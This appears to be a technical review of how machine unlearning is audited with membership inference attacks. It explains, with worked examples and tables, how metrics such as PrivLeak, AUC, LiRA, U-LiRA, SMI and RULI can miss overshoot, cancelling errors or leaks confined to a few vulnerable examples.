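Trying many candidates makes a chance pass likely. Suppose the candidates' PrivLeak values are spread evenly between −99.8 and 108.1. The 10-point pass band covers 4.8% of that range. With 65 candidates, the chance that at least one falls inside is 1 − 0.952^65, or 96%, even if none resembles a retrained model. Real scores tend to gather near the two ends, which lowers each candidate's chance of passing. But if that chance were only 1%, at least one of the 65 would still pass 48% of the time.

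Batorski and Swoboda tested 65 candidates in each run of an automated search. A language model writes ten loss functions and sets the number of training epochs for each. The search trains a model with each function, keeps the best ones and has the language model revise them, over two rounds. The ranking gives half its weight to utility and half to an average of the available forgetting measures. The paper gives text overlap and answer probability as examples of those measures but doesn't specify whether PrivLeak is included. The language model receives the full evaluation results when it revises a function, so PrivLeak could influence the search even if it isn't part of the ranking.

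The winning function for the news articles was

loss = 0.35 × min(log *p*(forget text) − log *p*(retain text), 1),

trained for eight epochs. The cap turns the push off only where the forget text is still much more likely than the retain text. In the other direction the loss can fall forever, as it can in gradient ascent. It has no minimum at the point where the forget text looks like unseen text, so the final PrivLeak depends heavily on when training stops, and the search chose that too.

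The resulting model has a PrivLeak of 4.38, inside the pass band, and is still usable, with a utility of 47.98 compared with 53.79 for the retrained model. It reproduces about as much of the forgotten text as the retrained model does, but it scores 51.24 on knowledge of the forget set, where the retrained model scores 33.32. Lee and colleagues measured 63.9 for the original model, so unlearning closed only about two fifths of the gap between the original and retrained models. This attack can no longer detect the articles from their wording, but much of the knowledge remains. The result also depends heavily on fitting the function to the benchmark, since a function that the same search had found for TOFU scored −99.78 on the news articles, about the same as no unlearning.

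None of the papers discussed here reports choosing a model by its PrivLeak score, but *H2DF* (2026) uses a similar rule. The method gives each forget example a target band. To choose among saved models, it checks 200 validation examples and picks the model with closest to half of them still below their bands. The rest may be inside their bands or far above them, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two. *H2DF* describes the rule as a practical heuristic, fixed before the full evaluation to avoid selecting on the test results, and reports "target occupancy" alongside the benchmark scores. If occupancy means the share of examples that end up inside their bands, it would show whether the chosen model has brought examples into their bands or pushed them past.

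*ShadowBench* (2026) selects models by a rule that directly favours overshoot. For each method, it tries five learning rates for up to three epochs, saving up to 15 models. It discards those that still name the person they should have forgotten and those that have collapsed, then picks the remaining model with the highest perplexity on the forget set. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so in the earlier example the rule would choose the model with a forget loss of 6 (perplexity about 403) over the one with a loss of 1.0 (perplexity 2.7). That's reasonable for a benchmark meant to suppress facts as deeply as possible, but an auditor who reused the selected models for a privacy test would be starting with the ones most likely to have overshot.

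Others follow *MUSE* and stop unlearning based on the model's utility. *SEPS* (2025) applies the same rule and settings to both corpora. This avoids selecting a model for its leakage score, but it doesn't prevent collapse, as plain gradient ascent showed. Selecting for the score may become more tempting as it gets easier to try other settings. *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a correction to its internal activations, and the operator can adjust the correction's strength while the model is running. Someone using such a method could try hundreds of strengths without any training, and would need a separate test to know whether the best one had scored well only by chance.

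### What two-sided scores catch

Defenders of these metrics can fairly argue that the worst mistakes here come from reading a score in only one direction or in isolation. The PrivLeak scores of 105.8 and 108.1 were clear warnings about the methods that received them. *MUSE* also reports utility in the same table, and nobody who reads the whole row for plain gradient ascent would deploy that model.

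Scores based on absolute gaps offer the same protection because they penalise overshoot. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such score, "tug-of-war", which uses the gap in accuracy on the forget set. ToW-MIA later adapted it to use the gap in MIA-efficacy instead.

The score also showed harm to the rest of the model. Zhao and colleagues used forget sets of 3,000 images and varied how closely they resembled the retain set in the model's internal representation. Methods that train on random wrong labels did very badly when the resemblance was strong. The suggested explanation is that forcing a wrong label on a forgotten image also makes the model give that label to similar images in the retain set, which lowers accuracy there. An attack score computed only on the forget set might not reflect this damage at all.

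Comparison with a retrained model can't reveal overshoot, however, when the retrained model's own count is already at or near zero. In the example with a threshold of 0.5, a retrained model would have forget losses near 1.0, so the attack would flag 0 of its 100 forget examples. It also flags 0 when the unlearned model's losses are near 6. The gap is therefore zero, and the attack term in ToW-MIA would be a perfect 1, although an AUC would reveal the overshoot. Overshoot has plenty of room to lower the count for the random CIFAR-10 pictures from earlier, because the retrained model's count is high, but almost none for an entire forgotten class.

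Multiplying the terms can also let a good attack result make up for a ruined model. *MUSE* has no tug-of-war score, but its news figures give a rough idea of how one would behave with two terms, one for the gap in AUC and one for the gap in utility:

| Model | AUC term | Utility term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.976 | 0.450 | 0.44 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.492 | 0.723 | 0.36 |
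| NPO + drift penalty | 0.550 | 0.904 | 0.50 |

The destroyed model scores higher than one that keeps half its utility, and not much lower than one that leaks almost as much as the original. Its utility term can't fall below 0.45 because the retrained model scores 55 out of 100. A minimum utility that every model must reach before its leakage score counts, like the collapse check in *ShadowBench*, would exclude the destroyed model.

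Assuming a baseline AUC of 0.47, the same two-term product gives the *EvoMU* model 0.92, although it still retains far more information about the forgotten articles than the retrained model does. No attack based on the likelihood the model assigns to the articles' wording will reliably detect that retained information, however many directions the attack checks.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that looks for signs that a record was removed, whereas the usual attack looks for signs that it was in the training data. The attacker sees only the text of the model's answers and scores each one on four kinds of abnormality. On one scale, for example, an answer scores 0.6 if it opens in the first person and 1 if it contains two or more negation words, because such wording suggests ignorance. The attack converts each of the four scores to a percentile and keeps the highest,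 so an answer needs to be abnormal in only one way to stand out.

This attack can catch a model that refuses or rambles when asked about the forget set, even without access to the model's losses. The retrained model's score is fixed at 0.5, which assumes that its answers about the forget set look as ordinary as its answers about anything else it never learned. Unlike the threshold of 0.5, the attack misses a model that has forgotten nothing, because that model's fluent, correct answers about the forget set don't look abnormal. An auditor would therefore have to run an ordinary membership test as well.

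## What happens when the attack is calibrated on models that were never unlearned?

An auditor usually calibrates a membership test by comparing the typical scores of retained training examples with those of unseen examples. A forgotten example belongs to neither group, because the model trained on it and unlearning then changed the model's response to it. Its score may therefore fall between those of the two groups or outside both.

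Hayes and colleagues plotted the scores of one CIFAR-10 picture when it was kept, forgotten or unseen. Before unlearning, its scores had the same distribution whether it was about to be forgotten or kept. After unlearning, its scores when forgotten overlapped with its scores when unseen, and its scores when kept were well separated from both. An attack calibrated to detect kept pictures would find little leakage here. An auditor needs to calibrate on forgotten pictures to find out whether they still differ from unseen ones.

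### LiRA and U-LiRA

Carlini and colleagues introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) in 2022. It calibrates separately for each example *z*, using the ratio

Pr(this model | *z* was in the training data) / Pr(this model | *z* was not in the training data).

A test that sets a threshold on this ratio identifies at least as many training examples as any other test with the same false-positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

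Nobody can calculate the probability of a whole network's weights, so LiRA approximates it. The auditor trains many reference models (also called shadow models), some with *z* and some without. The auditor records only *p*, the probability each model gives to the correct label for *z*, and converts it to φ = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out the values near 0 and 1. The auditor then fits a normal distribution to each group's φ values and checks which distribution makes the audited model's φ more likely.

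In LiRA, the first group of models trained on *z* and kept it. U-LiRA, the version that Hayes and colleagues designed for unlearning, replaces them with models that trained on *z* and then unlearned it:

1. Draw a training set that includes *z* and train a model on it.
2. Apply the unlearning algorithm to that model to remove *z*.
3. Train another model on the same data without *z*.
4. Record φ for *z* on the unlearned model and on the retrained one.
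5. Repeat many times, then fit a normal distribution to each group of values.
6. Measure φ for *z* on the model under audit. Divide its density under the "unlearned" distribution by the sum of its densities under both, and answer "forgotten" if the result is above one half.

An invented example shows how much the replacement matters. Suppose φ averages 6 in models that kept *z*, 2 in models that never saw it and −1 in models that unlearned it, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. These averages correspond to confidences of about 99.8%, 88% and 27%. The audited model has a φ of −1, which is seven standard deviations from LiRA's "member" average but only three from its "unseen" average, so LiRA gives odds of about 490 million to one that *z* was never in the training data. U-LiRA gives odds of 90 to one that the model unlearned it.

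### The experiments on CIFAR-10 and PaLM 2

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's training pictures. They then made 40 unlearned versions of each classifier, using a different forget set of 200 pictures from one class each time. Half of the resulting 10,240 models served as reference models and the other half as targets. Each picture had 128 reference scores from models that had unlearned it and 128 from models that were never trained on it.

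The comparison was a population attack, which applies the same rule to every example. It fits a simple classifier to the target model's outputs on half of the forget set and an equal number of unseen pictures, then tries to tell the remaining forget-set pictures from unseen ones. Before any unlearning, both this attack and U-LiRA were right more than 78% of the time. The two best unlearning methods, SCRUB and the sparsity method of Jia and colleagues, brought the population attack below 55%. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's while keeping its predictions on the retain set close. Against these two methods, U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times the population attack's. If the population attack was right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would have been right 58% to 62% of the time. That is a real leak, although an attacker would still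 often be wrong about a typical picture.

The population attack was a generous choice because it was trained on labelled forget examples using the same model that was being audited. Its main weakness was that it couldn't account for some pictures being harder than others. The gap between the two attacks therefore reflects the effect of calibrating for each example more than the effect of calibrating on unlearned models. Hayes and colleagues also tried the other common population attacks, including ones calibrated on retain and test pictures, which did even worse.

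The second experiment used PaLM 2 S, a Google language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 general prompts and answers, plus 300 added examples: 100 random strings, 100 made-up private details, such as a salary, and 100 false answers. They then tried to unlearn one of these groups of 100. When they used further training on the retain set to do this, U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher for the private details and the false answers, far above the population attack's. For the random strings, its accuracy fell sharply after two passes, when the losses on forgotten and unseen strings overlapped, then climbed to 100% as the losses on forgotten strings overshot those on unseen ones. U-LiRA detected the overshoot without modification because its reference models had overshot too.

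The 80% figure may be somewhat too high. The "never seen" reference models trained only on the general prompts, but each unlearned model had also trained on the 200 extra examples it was supposed to keep. A properly retrained model would have trained on those too. Some of the difference U-LiRA detected may therefore come from the kept examples.

U-LiRA can also miss a leak when a normal distribution fits the scores badly. Hayes and colleagues constructed a case in which the unlearned scores form two humps, with the same mean and spread as the single hump of unseen scores. U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, while a version that estimated the shape of each distribution from the data was right nearly 80% of the time. For one real CIFAR-10 picture with skewed scores, the figures were 50.1% and 55.6%, so an auditor who used only the standard version would have reported no leakage.

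### A forgetting score between 0 and 1

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, short for Statistical Membership Inference, express the calibration problem as a bound on the attack's error. With high probability,

error on the forget set ≤ error on the calibration data + sampling error + √(½ log *M*).

*M* is the largest ratio of a feature's frequency in the calibration data to its frequency in the forget set, across all possible features of the model's output. If the two distributions match, *M* is 1 and the extra term is 0. The term is 0.22 when *M* is 1.1 and 0.59 when *M* is 2. When *M* is above about 7.4, the term exceeds 1 and the bound is uninformative, because an error rate can't be higher than 1.

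The bound alone doesn't establish Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the mismatch is unavoidable and makes audits too optimistic, because it only limits how large the error could be. The extra term can also be large when unlearning is perfect. Suppose that half of the calibration examples are kept and half are unseen, and that the model has very high confidence on 90% of the kept examples and 10% of the unseen ones. Perfectly forgotten examples behave like unseen ones, so the model has very high confidence on 10% of them, compared with 50% of the calibration examples. *M* is then at least 5 and the extra term at least 0.90.

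SMI replaces the attack with an estimate for the whole forget set. It looks for the mixture of kept and unseen examples whose features best match those of the forget set:

forget set ≈ (1 − ρ) × kept examples + ρ × unseen examples, with ρ between 0 and 1.

A ρ of 0 means the forget set looks entirely like training data, and a ρ of 1 means it looks entirely unseen. The simpler version sets ρ by matching covariances, which describe how features vary together. The better-performing version, SMI-M, matches averages after applying a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are.

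We can test how SMI-M handles overshoot with the earlier classifier example, where losses are near 0.1 on kept examples and near 1.0 on unseen ones. With a linear kernel and the loss as the only feature, ρ before any restriction is (forget loss − 0.1) / (1.0 − 0.1). The last column uses a Gaussian kernel, Sun and colleagues' default, with a width of 0.9.

| Forget losses | ρ without the limits, linear kernel | Reported ρ, linear kernel | Reported ρ, Gaussian kernel |
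|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Near 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Near 2.0 | 2.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Near 6 | 6.56 | 1 | 0.50 |

Moderate overshoot gets a perfect score with either kernel. With the Gaussian kernel, extreme overshoot looks like unfinished forgetting. Examples with a loss of 6 have almost no similarity to either group, so the best match is half of each. A developer who trusted that 0.50 might run more gradient ascent. The covariance version has a different weakness. Its formula doesn't use the forget set's average, so adding the same amount to every forget example's features would leave ρ unchanged.

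Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture assumption can fail. When they used adversarial examples to fake unlearning, the estimate came out far above 10, which they suggest treating as a warning. An auditor would see that warning only after removing the limits on ρ. Even then, the last row of the table would give no warning, because the Gaussian estimate without limits is 0.50. Sun and colleagues also mention a more promising check, how well the best mixture fits. In the Gaussian example, the squared misfit is 0.04 at a loss of 0.6 and 1.80 at a loss of 6. An auditor who reported the misfit next to ρ would notice that no mixture of kept and unseen examples resembles the forget set.

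The main experiments measured ρ on retrained image classifiers and counted a higher value as more accurate, since a retrained model has nothing left to forget. For a random 5% of CIFAR-10, SMI-M gave 92.4%. LiRA labelled 87.8% of the forget examples as unseen, and RULI, an attack that explicitly models the unlearning step, labelled 87.9%. But a score that always returned 100% would look the most accurate by this standard. The results for a random 5% of CIFAR-100 are more useful. SMI-M gave the retrained model 89.8%, SCRUB 76.3%, fine-tuning 63.0% and Fisher forgetting, which makes a single update to the weights, 32.5%. None of the three methods scored above retraining, so these results don't test how SMI-M handles overshoot.

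They do show that a model that never saw the data can be expected to score near 90%, not 100%. The score also depends on the kernel's width. At a quarter of the default width, the same retrained model scored 24.4%.

### Thresholds taken from another model

Many attacks that give a yes-or-no answer use a threshold chosen on a different model, such as the retrained one. This can produce a false zero even without overshoot. Suppose the retrained model has losses near 0.1 on the retain set and near 1.0 on unseen data, and the auditor sets the threshold at 0.5. Unlearning has slightly damaged the unlearned model, so its losses are near 0.6 on the retain set, 0.7 on the forget set and 1.5 on unseen data. No forget example has a loss below 0.5 on either model, so the gap between the models is zero. Yet a threshold of 1.1 would perfectly separate the forget set from unseen data on the unlearned model.

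Transferring a threshold weakens attacks even on ordinary models with no unlearning involved. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, compared thresholds chosen with the target model's true membership labels and thresholds chosen on five reference models. The table gives some of their results as accuracy on equal numbers of training and unseen examples:

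| Attack | Target model | Threshold from the target | Threshold from reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.2% | 67.5% |
| LiRA | Four-layer network, CIFAR-100 | 63.7% | 55.6% |
| Modified entropy | WideResNet, ImageNet100 | 63.0% | 56.1% |
| Quantile | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Quantile | WideResNet, ImageNet100 | 57.3% | 51.1% |

On the four-layer network, LiRA lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Chen and colleagues recommend the quantile attack, which predicts a separate threshold for each example, because its accuracy usually changes little. On ImageNet100, however, the transfer left it barely better than chance. All of these reference models were trained on data from the same source as the target's. Unlearning adds another difference between the reference models and the target, so the loss could be larger.

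Transferring an attack can make retraining look worse than approximate unlearning. In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) compared a method that has a mathematical guarantee with several others, using an attack that Min Chen and colleagues published in 2021. On CIFAR-10, the attack's AUC was 88.7% for the retrained model, 87.6% for gradient ascent and 87.2% for the certified method. Zhang and colleagues interpret a higher attack success rate as a sign that more information remains. That would mean retraining removes less information than gradient ascent, which can't be right because the retrained model never had the information.

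Their explanation is that the attack learned from retrained reference models before they applied it to the other methods, so it would suit the retrained model best. This is plausible, but the differences are small. The certified method's AUC was 1.5 points below the retrained model's, and its standard deviation over three runs was 1.1 points.

The attack also compares the model's outputs before and after unlearning. Every AUC is so high because even perfect retraining doesn't protect against someone who kept the original model. A low score may just mean that the method changed the outputs in a way the attack hadn't learned to recognise.

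### The chosen attack can change the ranking

Hayes and colleagues found that U-LiRA and the population attack ranked unlearning methods in a similar order. They suggest that an attack that needs little compute may be good enough to tell which of two methods is better, even if it understates how much both leak. Later comparisons give less reason for confidence in such rankings.

Chen and colleagues trained a range of attacks on a retrained model, with the retain set as members and the test set as non-members. They applied the attacks to models unlearned with SalUn and with SFR-on, another gradient-based method, and scored each method by how close the attack's accuracy on the unlearned model came to its accuracy on the retrained model. The forget set was either one CIFAR-100 class or a random 5%, 10% or 50% of the training data. Under the more accurate attacks, SFR-on generally scored better,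 except at 50%, where SalUn did. But the size of the difference and the better-scoring method both varied between attacks, so a researcher who reported only one attack could have named either method the better one.

Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, report two attacks side by side. RMIA compares the probability that the unlearned model gives to the correct label with the average from four models trained on the retain set. The other attack uses the loss alone. These are their AUCs after unlearning a random 1% of CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

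| Model | RMIA | Loss attack |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 50.0% | 50.8% |
| Bad Teacher | 49.9% | 47.3% |
| SalUn | 50.1% | 48.4% |
| ReGUn (their own method) | 48.9% | 47.1% |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| AMUN (uses adversarial examples) | 44.2% | 41.7% |

Under RMIA, Bad Teacher is almost indistinguishable from retraining, while sparse fine-tuning is 3.9 points away. The order reverses with the loss attack, which puts sparse fine-tuning 1.3 points from retraining and Bad Teacher 3.5. The choice of attack also affects the paper's overall score, which averages the gap in attack AUC with the gaps in accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets. ReGUn ranks first when the score includes RMIA and fourth when it includes the loss attack.

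Some of this disagreement may be chance, because the forget set had only about 450 pictures and SalUn's RMIA result had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. Even so, it suggests why Hayes and colleagues saw a stable order. Their methods ranged from one that left most examples about as exposed as before to others that substantially reduced the risk, and almost any reasonable attack can rank methods that far apart. When methods are within a few points of retraining, their order depends much more on the choice of attack.

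### Defences that hide the signal

An attack also depends on a particular signal, usually the model's confidence. A defence can disguise that signal without removing the leak. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues call this confidence masking in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020). One such defence, MemGuard, alters the confidence scores users receive without changing any predicted label.

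Suppose an unlearned classifier reported 90% confidence in every answer. An attack based on confidence would then have an AUC of exactly 0.5 on correctly labelled pictures, even if the model had forgotten nothing.

The labels can still give the training data away. The simplest label-only attack guesses that an example was in the training data if the model labels it correctly. With equal numbers of training and unseen examples, its accuracy is

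½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues get more information from the labels by shifting or rotating a picture slightly and checking whether its label changes, or by searching for the smallest change that flips the label. Training examples usually keep their labels under larger changes than other examples do. In logistic regression, the distance from an example to the point where its label flips is φ divided by the length of the weight vector, so measuring the distance recovers the hidden confidence. Deep networks have no exact formula like this, but they found that the attack based on this distance did at least as well as earlier attacks that used the full confidence scores. MemGuard and a second masking defence had little or no effect on it.

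According to the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021), Song and Mittal re-examined MemGuard with attacks that still used confidence scores. They applied simple measures to the model's outputs and found that the defended models remained vulnerable.

*OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks typically need many queries and struggle to identify training examples when the attacker can tolerate few false positives. Overshoot would complicate these attacks further, because the model might change its label for a forgotten picture unusually easily, and an auditor would have to check for that too.

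*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) found the same problem across a wider set of training defences. The original evaluations had often used weak attacks or hadn't adapted the attack to the defence. Stronger, adapted attacks revealed much more leakage and completely changed how the defences ranked. None was competitive with well-tuned DP-SGD, which limits each example's effect on training and adds noise. The *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) says the paper shows that evaluations can underestimate leakage by orders of magnitude. These defences aren't unlearning methods, but an unlearning method can just as easily alter the one signal that its evaluation measures.

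A strong reputation also doesn't guarantee that an attack suits the model being tested. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with DP-SGD. LiRA was right only 52.0% of the time, which looks like almost complete protection, but an attack based on a modified entropy score was right 70.3% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was 95.7% on training data and 67.7% on test data. An auditor could have calculated from those two accuracies, before running any attack, that even the simplest label-only attack would be right 64.0% of the time.

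### What reference models cost

Sun and colleagues report that training one reference classifier for CIFAR-100 took about 41 minutes. At that rate, training the eight they used when timing LiRA would take about five and a half hours. SMI-M took 4.3 seconds once the model's outputs were available. But SMI-M needs at least about 20 forgotten examples per class, so an auditor can't learn much from it about one person's record, whereas reference models let an auditor test a single example.

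RMIA, as Mirlach and colleagues use it, is a compromise because its four reference models show how difficult each example is for a model that never saw it, but not how forgotten examples tend to look, since none of the four has been through unlearning. An AUC such as AMUN's 44.2% still points to overshoot, but opposite errors can cancel out.

Full U-LiRA is too expensive for a large language model. Hayes and colleagues cite a cost of $100 million for training GPT-4, so ten such reference models would cost $1 billion. Once the developer had trained one on the whole retain set, it could release that model instead of unlearning the original.

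Producing the reference models takes a manageable amount of compute when the forget set entered only during fine-tuning, because they can all start from the same pretrained model. Hayes and colleagues report using 2,400 models in their PaLM 2 experiment, but the procedure they describe seems to need only 160: 20 fine-tuned without the extra examples, 20 fine-tuned with them and 120 unlearned versions. They used ten reference models in each group. With so few, the estimate of a group's average is typically off by about a third of a standard deviation, and the estimate of the standard deviation by about a quarter.

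If the forget set was part of pretraining, a developer can still test the unlearning method by running U-LiRA on much smaller models. A method that leaks badly on those models is a poor candidate for the large one. Low leakage on them is weaker evidence, because a larger model may memorise more of the forget set and need a different stopping point.

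## Which forgotten examples does an average score hide?

As the uneven model in the ten-loss example showed, large errors in opposite directions can produce an AUC of 0.5. Suppose an auditor compares 100 forget examples with 100 holdout examples, whose losses are all near 1.0. Unlearning has barely affected 50 of the forget examples, whose losses are still near 0.1, and has pushed the other 50 up to about 6. The familiar examples have the lower loss in all 5,000 of their pairs with holdout examples, and the strange ones have it in none of theirs, so

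AUC = (5,000 + 0) / 10,000 = 0.5.

An attacker who labels every example with a loss below 0.5 or above 4 as part of the forget set will identify all 100 forget examples with no false positives.

More generally, suppose a share *a* of the forget set looks more familiar than every holdout example, a share *b* looks stranger than every one, and the rest look just like holdout examples. Then

AUC = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) / 2 = ½ + (*a* − *b*) / 2.

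The AUC depends only on the difference between the shares of the forget set that err in each direction. It is 0.5 whether each share is 1% or 50%, and with a baseline of 0.5, PrivLeak is zero in both cases.

### Detecting errors that cancel

*An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Dowd, Blette and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that the AUC is 0.5, from a strong one, that the whole ROC curve lies on the diagonal. The strong hypothesis implies the weak one, but not the reverse. Two normal distributions with the same mean and different spreads satisfy only the weak one. For example, if the forget scores have twice the standard deviation of the holdout scores, the AUC is exactly 0.5. A threshold that 1% of holdout examples exceed will still catch 12% of the forget examples, and a rule that flags both extremes with the same 1% false positive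 rate will catch 20%.

A histogram of both groups' losses shows this kind of cancellation clearly. In the example with 100 forget examples, it would show one cluster of forget losses on each side of the holdout losses. A distance between the two distributions can also detect the cancellation. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap, which TOFU uses for forget quality, is 0.5 here, because half the forget losses and none of the holdout losses are below 0.5. With 100 examples in each group, the p-value is about 3 in 100 billion.

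Medical researchers have the same problem when a disease can either raise or lower a measurement. *The length of the receiver operating characteristic curve* proposes two remedies. One is a Youden index with two cut-offs, which is the largest achievable difference between the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate when a test can flag both extremes. In the example it is 1, compared with 0.5 for a single cut-off. The other is the length of the ROC curve, which is about 1.41 for the diagonal and reaches its maximum of 2 in the example. An auditor would have to smooth the curve before measuring it, because a curve drawn directly from untied scores is a staircase whose length is always 2.

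A leak can exist even when the histograms are identical. Suppose an easy picture would have a loss of 0.1 on a retrained model and a hard one a loss of 1.0, and unlearning swaps the two values. The histogram, the AUC and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap all stay the same, although both pictures now have abnormal losses. An auditor has to compare each example with its own expected score to detect the swap, as U-LiRA does.

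Hayes and colleagues found that several unlearning algorithms made some forget examples less vulnerable to attack and others more vulnerable. Examples are forgotten at different speeds, so a stopping point that suits one can be too early or too late for another. A simple attempt to choose separate stopping points for different examples didn't solve the problem. With SCRUB and the sparsity method, more than half of the training examples outside the forget set also became easier to identify, a harm that a score computed only on the forget set can't include.

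### A few exposed examples among many safe ones

An average can also hide a leak that affects only a few people. Suppose 2% of the forget set leaks completely, so that those examples look more familiar than every holdout example, and the other 98% look just like holdout examples. The AUC is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. The true-positive rate is 2% plus the share of the other 98% that exceeds the threshold by chance:

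| Measure | No leak | 2% leak completely | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 1% | 2.98% | 3 |
| True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives | 0.1% | 2.10% | 21 |
| True-positive rate at 0.01% false positives | 0.01% | 2.01% | 201 |

With 10,000 forget examples and 10,000 holdout examples, the 0.1% false-positive threshold flags about 210 forget examples and 10 holdout examples. An attacker who assumed that every flagged example came from the forget set would be right about 95% of the time. But with a baseline of 0.5, PrivLeak would be only 2% from zero. Up to 5% of the forget set could leak completely before the score left *MUSE*'s pass band.

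An auditor should also calculate the rate for unusually high losses, because a threshold for low ones would miss examples that had overshot.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), which introduced LiRA, uses two imaginary attacks to argue for evaluating attacks at low false-positive rates. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both are 50.05% accurate on average, but only the first seriously harms anyone.

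Averages can exaggerate a threat too. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack based only on the loss was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest losses, where it was most confident that it had found training data, it was right only 48% of the time. The attack was good at recognising pictures that were not in the training data, which raised its average.

Researchers who develop membership attacks now often treat the AUC as secondary. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports it only for comparison with earlier work, and relies on the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates and the partial AUC over that range. In *ImpMIA* (2025), two attacks on CIFAR-10 both have an AUC of about 0.81, but one fails at low false-positive rates. Unlearning research was slower to change. *Gone but Not Forgotten*, by Grimes, Abidi and colleagues, found that unlearning papers reported attack results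 almost entirely as accuracy or recall, both of which are averages.

A low false-positive rate doesn't fully solve the problem, because the true-positive rate is still an average over the forget set. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* shows this with a deliberately absurd "defence" that publishes whether one particular person was in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. Any attack on it satisfies

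true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + 1 / |*D*|,

where |*D*| is the number of examples in the evaluation. With 50,000 examples, the attack can beat chance by at most 0.002 percentage points, although one person has no privacy at all.

The same paper measured how much the risk varies among real pictures, using 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. For each picture, it calculated how often LiRA would correctly identify the picture as training data, with a threshold that gave 0.1% false positives for that picture across training runs. The rate was 99.9% for the most vulnerable picture. A standard evaluation, which applies one threshold to all the pictures, gave a true-positive rate of only about 4% at 0.1% false positives. The most exposed pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. None of the models had undergone unlearning, but the results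 show which examples will be hardest for an unlearning method to remove.

### RULI and the hardest pictures to forget

In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) designed an audit called RULI around such examples. They used LiRA with 256 models to find the training pictures that a model memorises most. In CIFAR-10, 627 of 25,000 pictures qualified (2.5%), and in CIFAR-100, 2,583 did (10.3%). They then put vulnerable pictures in the forget set as canaries, alongside safer ones, and measured leakage on the canaries alone.

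RULI separates two questions that a single leakage score can mix together. In its privacy game, the attacker has only the unlearned model and must decide whether a picture was forgotten or never seen. Its efficacy game tests how closely unlearning imitates retraining and doesn't represent a realistic attack. The attacker receives one output, either from the unlearned model on a forgotten picture or from a retrained model on an unseen one, and must decide which it is.

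The games need different reference models. U-LiRA compares models that unlearned a picture with retrained models that never saw it. For privacy, RULI replaces the retrained models with ones that never saw the picture but unlearned other data. This is closer to the attacker's situation, because unlearning can change a model's response even to pictures it never saw. Naderloui and colleagues found that these responses clearly differed from retrained models' responses in a sample of CIFAR-10 pictures.

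They also ran their own implementation of U-LiRA and varied the attack and the targets separately. These are averages over ten runs on CIFAR-10:

| Targets | Attack | Accuracy on SCRUB | True-positive rate at 1% false positives, SCRUB | Same rate, sparsity method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures from one class | U-LiRA | 53.8% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Random pictures from one class | RULI | 53.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
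| Vulnerable pictures among safe ones | U-LiRA | 62.8% | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| Vulnerable pictures among safe ones | RULI | 65.5% | 11.8% | 1.4% |

For SCRUB, the choice of targets affected the true-positive rate far more than the choice of attack. Changing the targets raised U-LiRA's rate from 1.1% to 8.6%, while changing only the attack raised the rate to 1.7%. The sparsity method leaked little under either attack, and U-LiRA did slightly better than RULI on the vulnerable pictures.

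The sparsity method also shows why efficacy needs its own test. RULI's guesses were correct only 54.4% of the time in the privacy game, so an attacker would struggle to tell which vulnerable pictures the model had forgotten. In the efficacy game they were correct 81.1% of the time, so the model was easy to distinguish from a retrained one.

The gap was larger when RULI was compared with an average-case attack, which uses one rule for every picture. With both attacks targeting the canaries, RULI's true-positive rate at 1% false positives was on average 11.9 times as high on CIFAR-10 and 9.4 times as high on CIFAR-100 across four unlearning methods. For a larger image model fine-tuned on TinyImageNet and unlearned with SCRUB, the average-case attack had an AUC of 49.6% on random forget pictures, very close to the 50% that indicates no leakage. RULI had an AUC of 69.5% on planted vulnerable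 pictures and identified 10.9% of them at 1% false positives.

These rates are rough because a typical test had 250 forgotten and 250 unseen canaries, so a 1% false-positive rate is only two or three pictures. Results also depended heavily on settings. On CIFAR-100, running one fewer unlearning step raised the true-positive rate to 24.5%.

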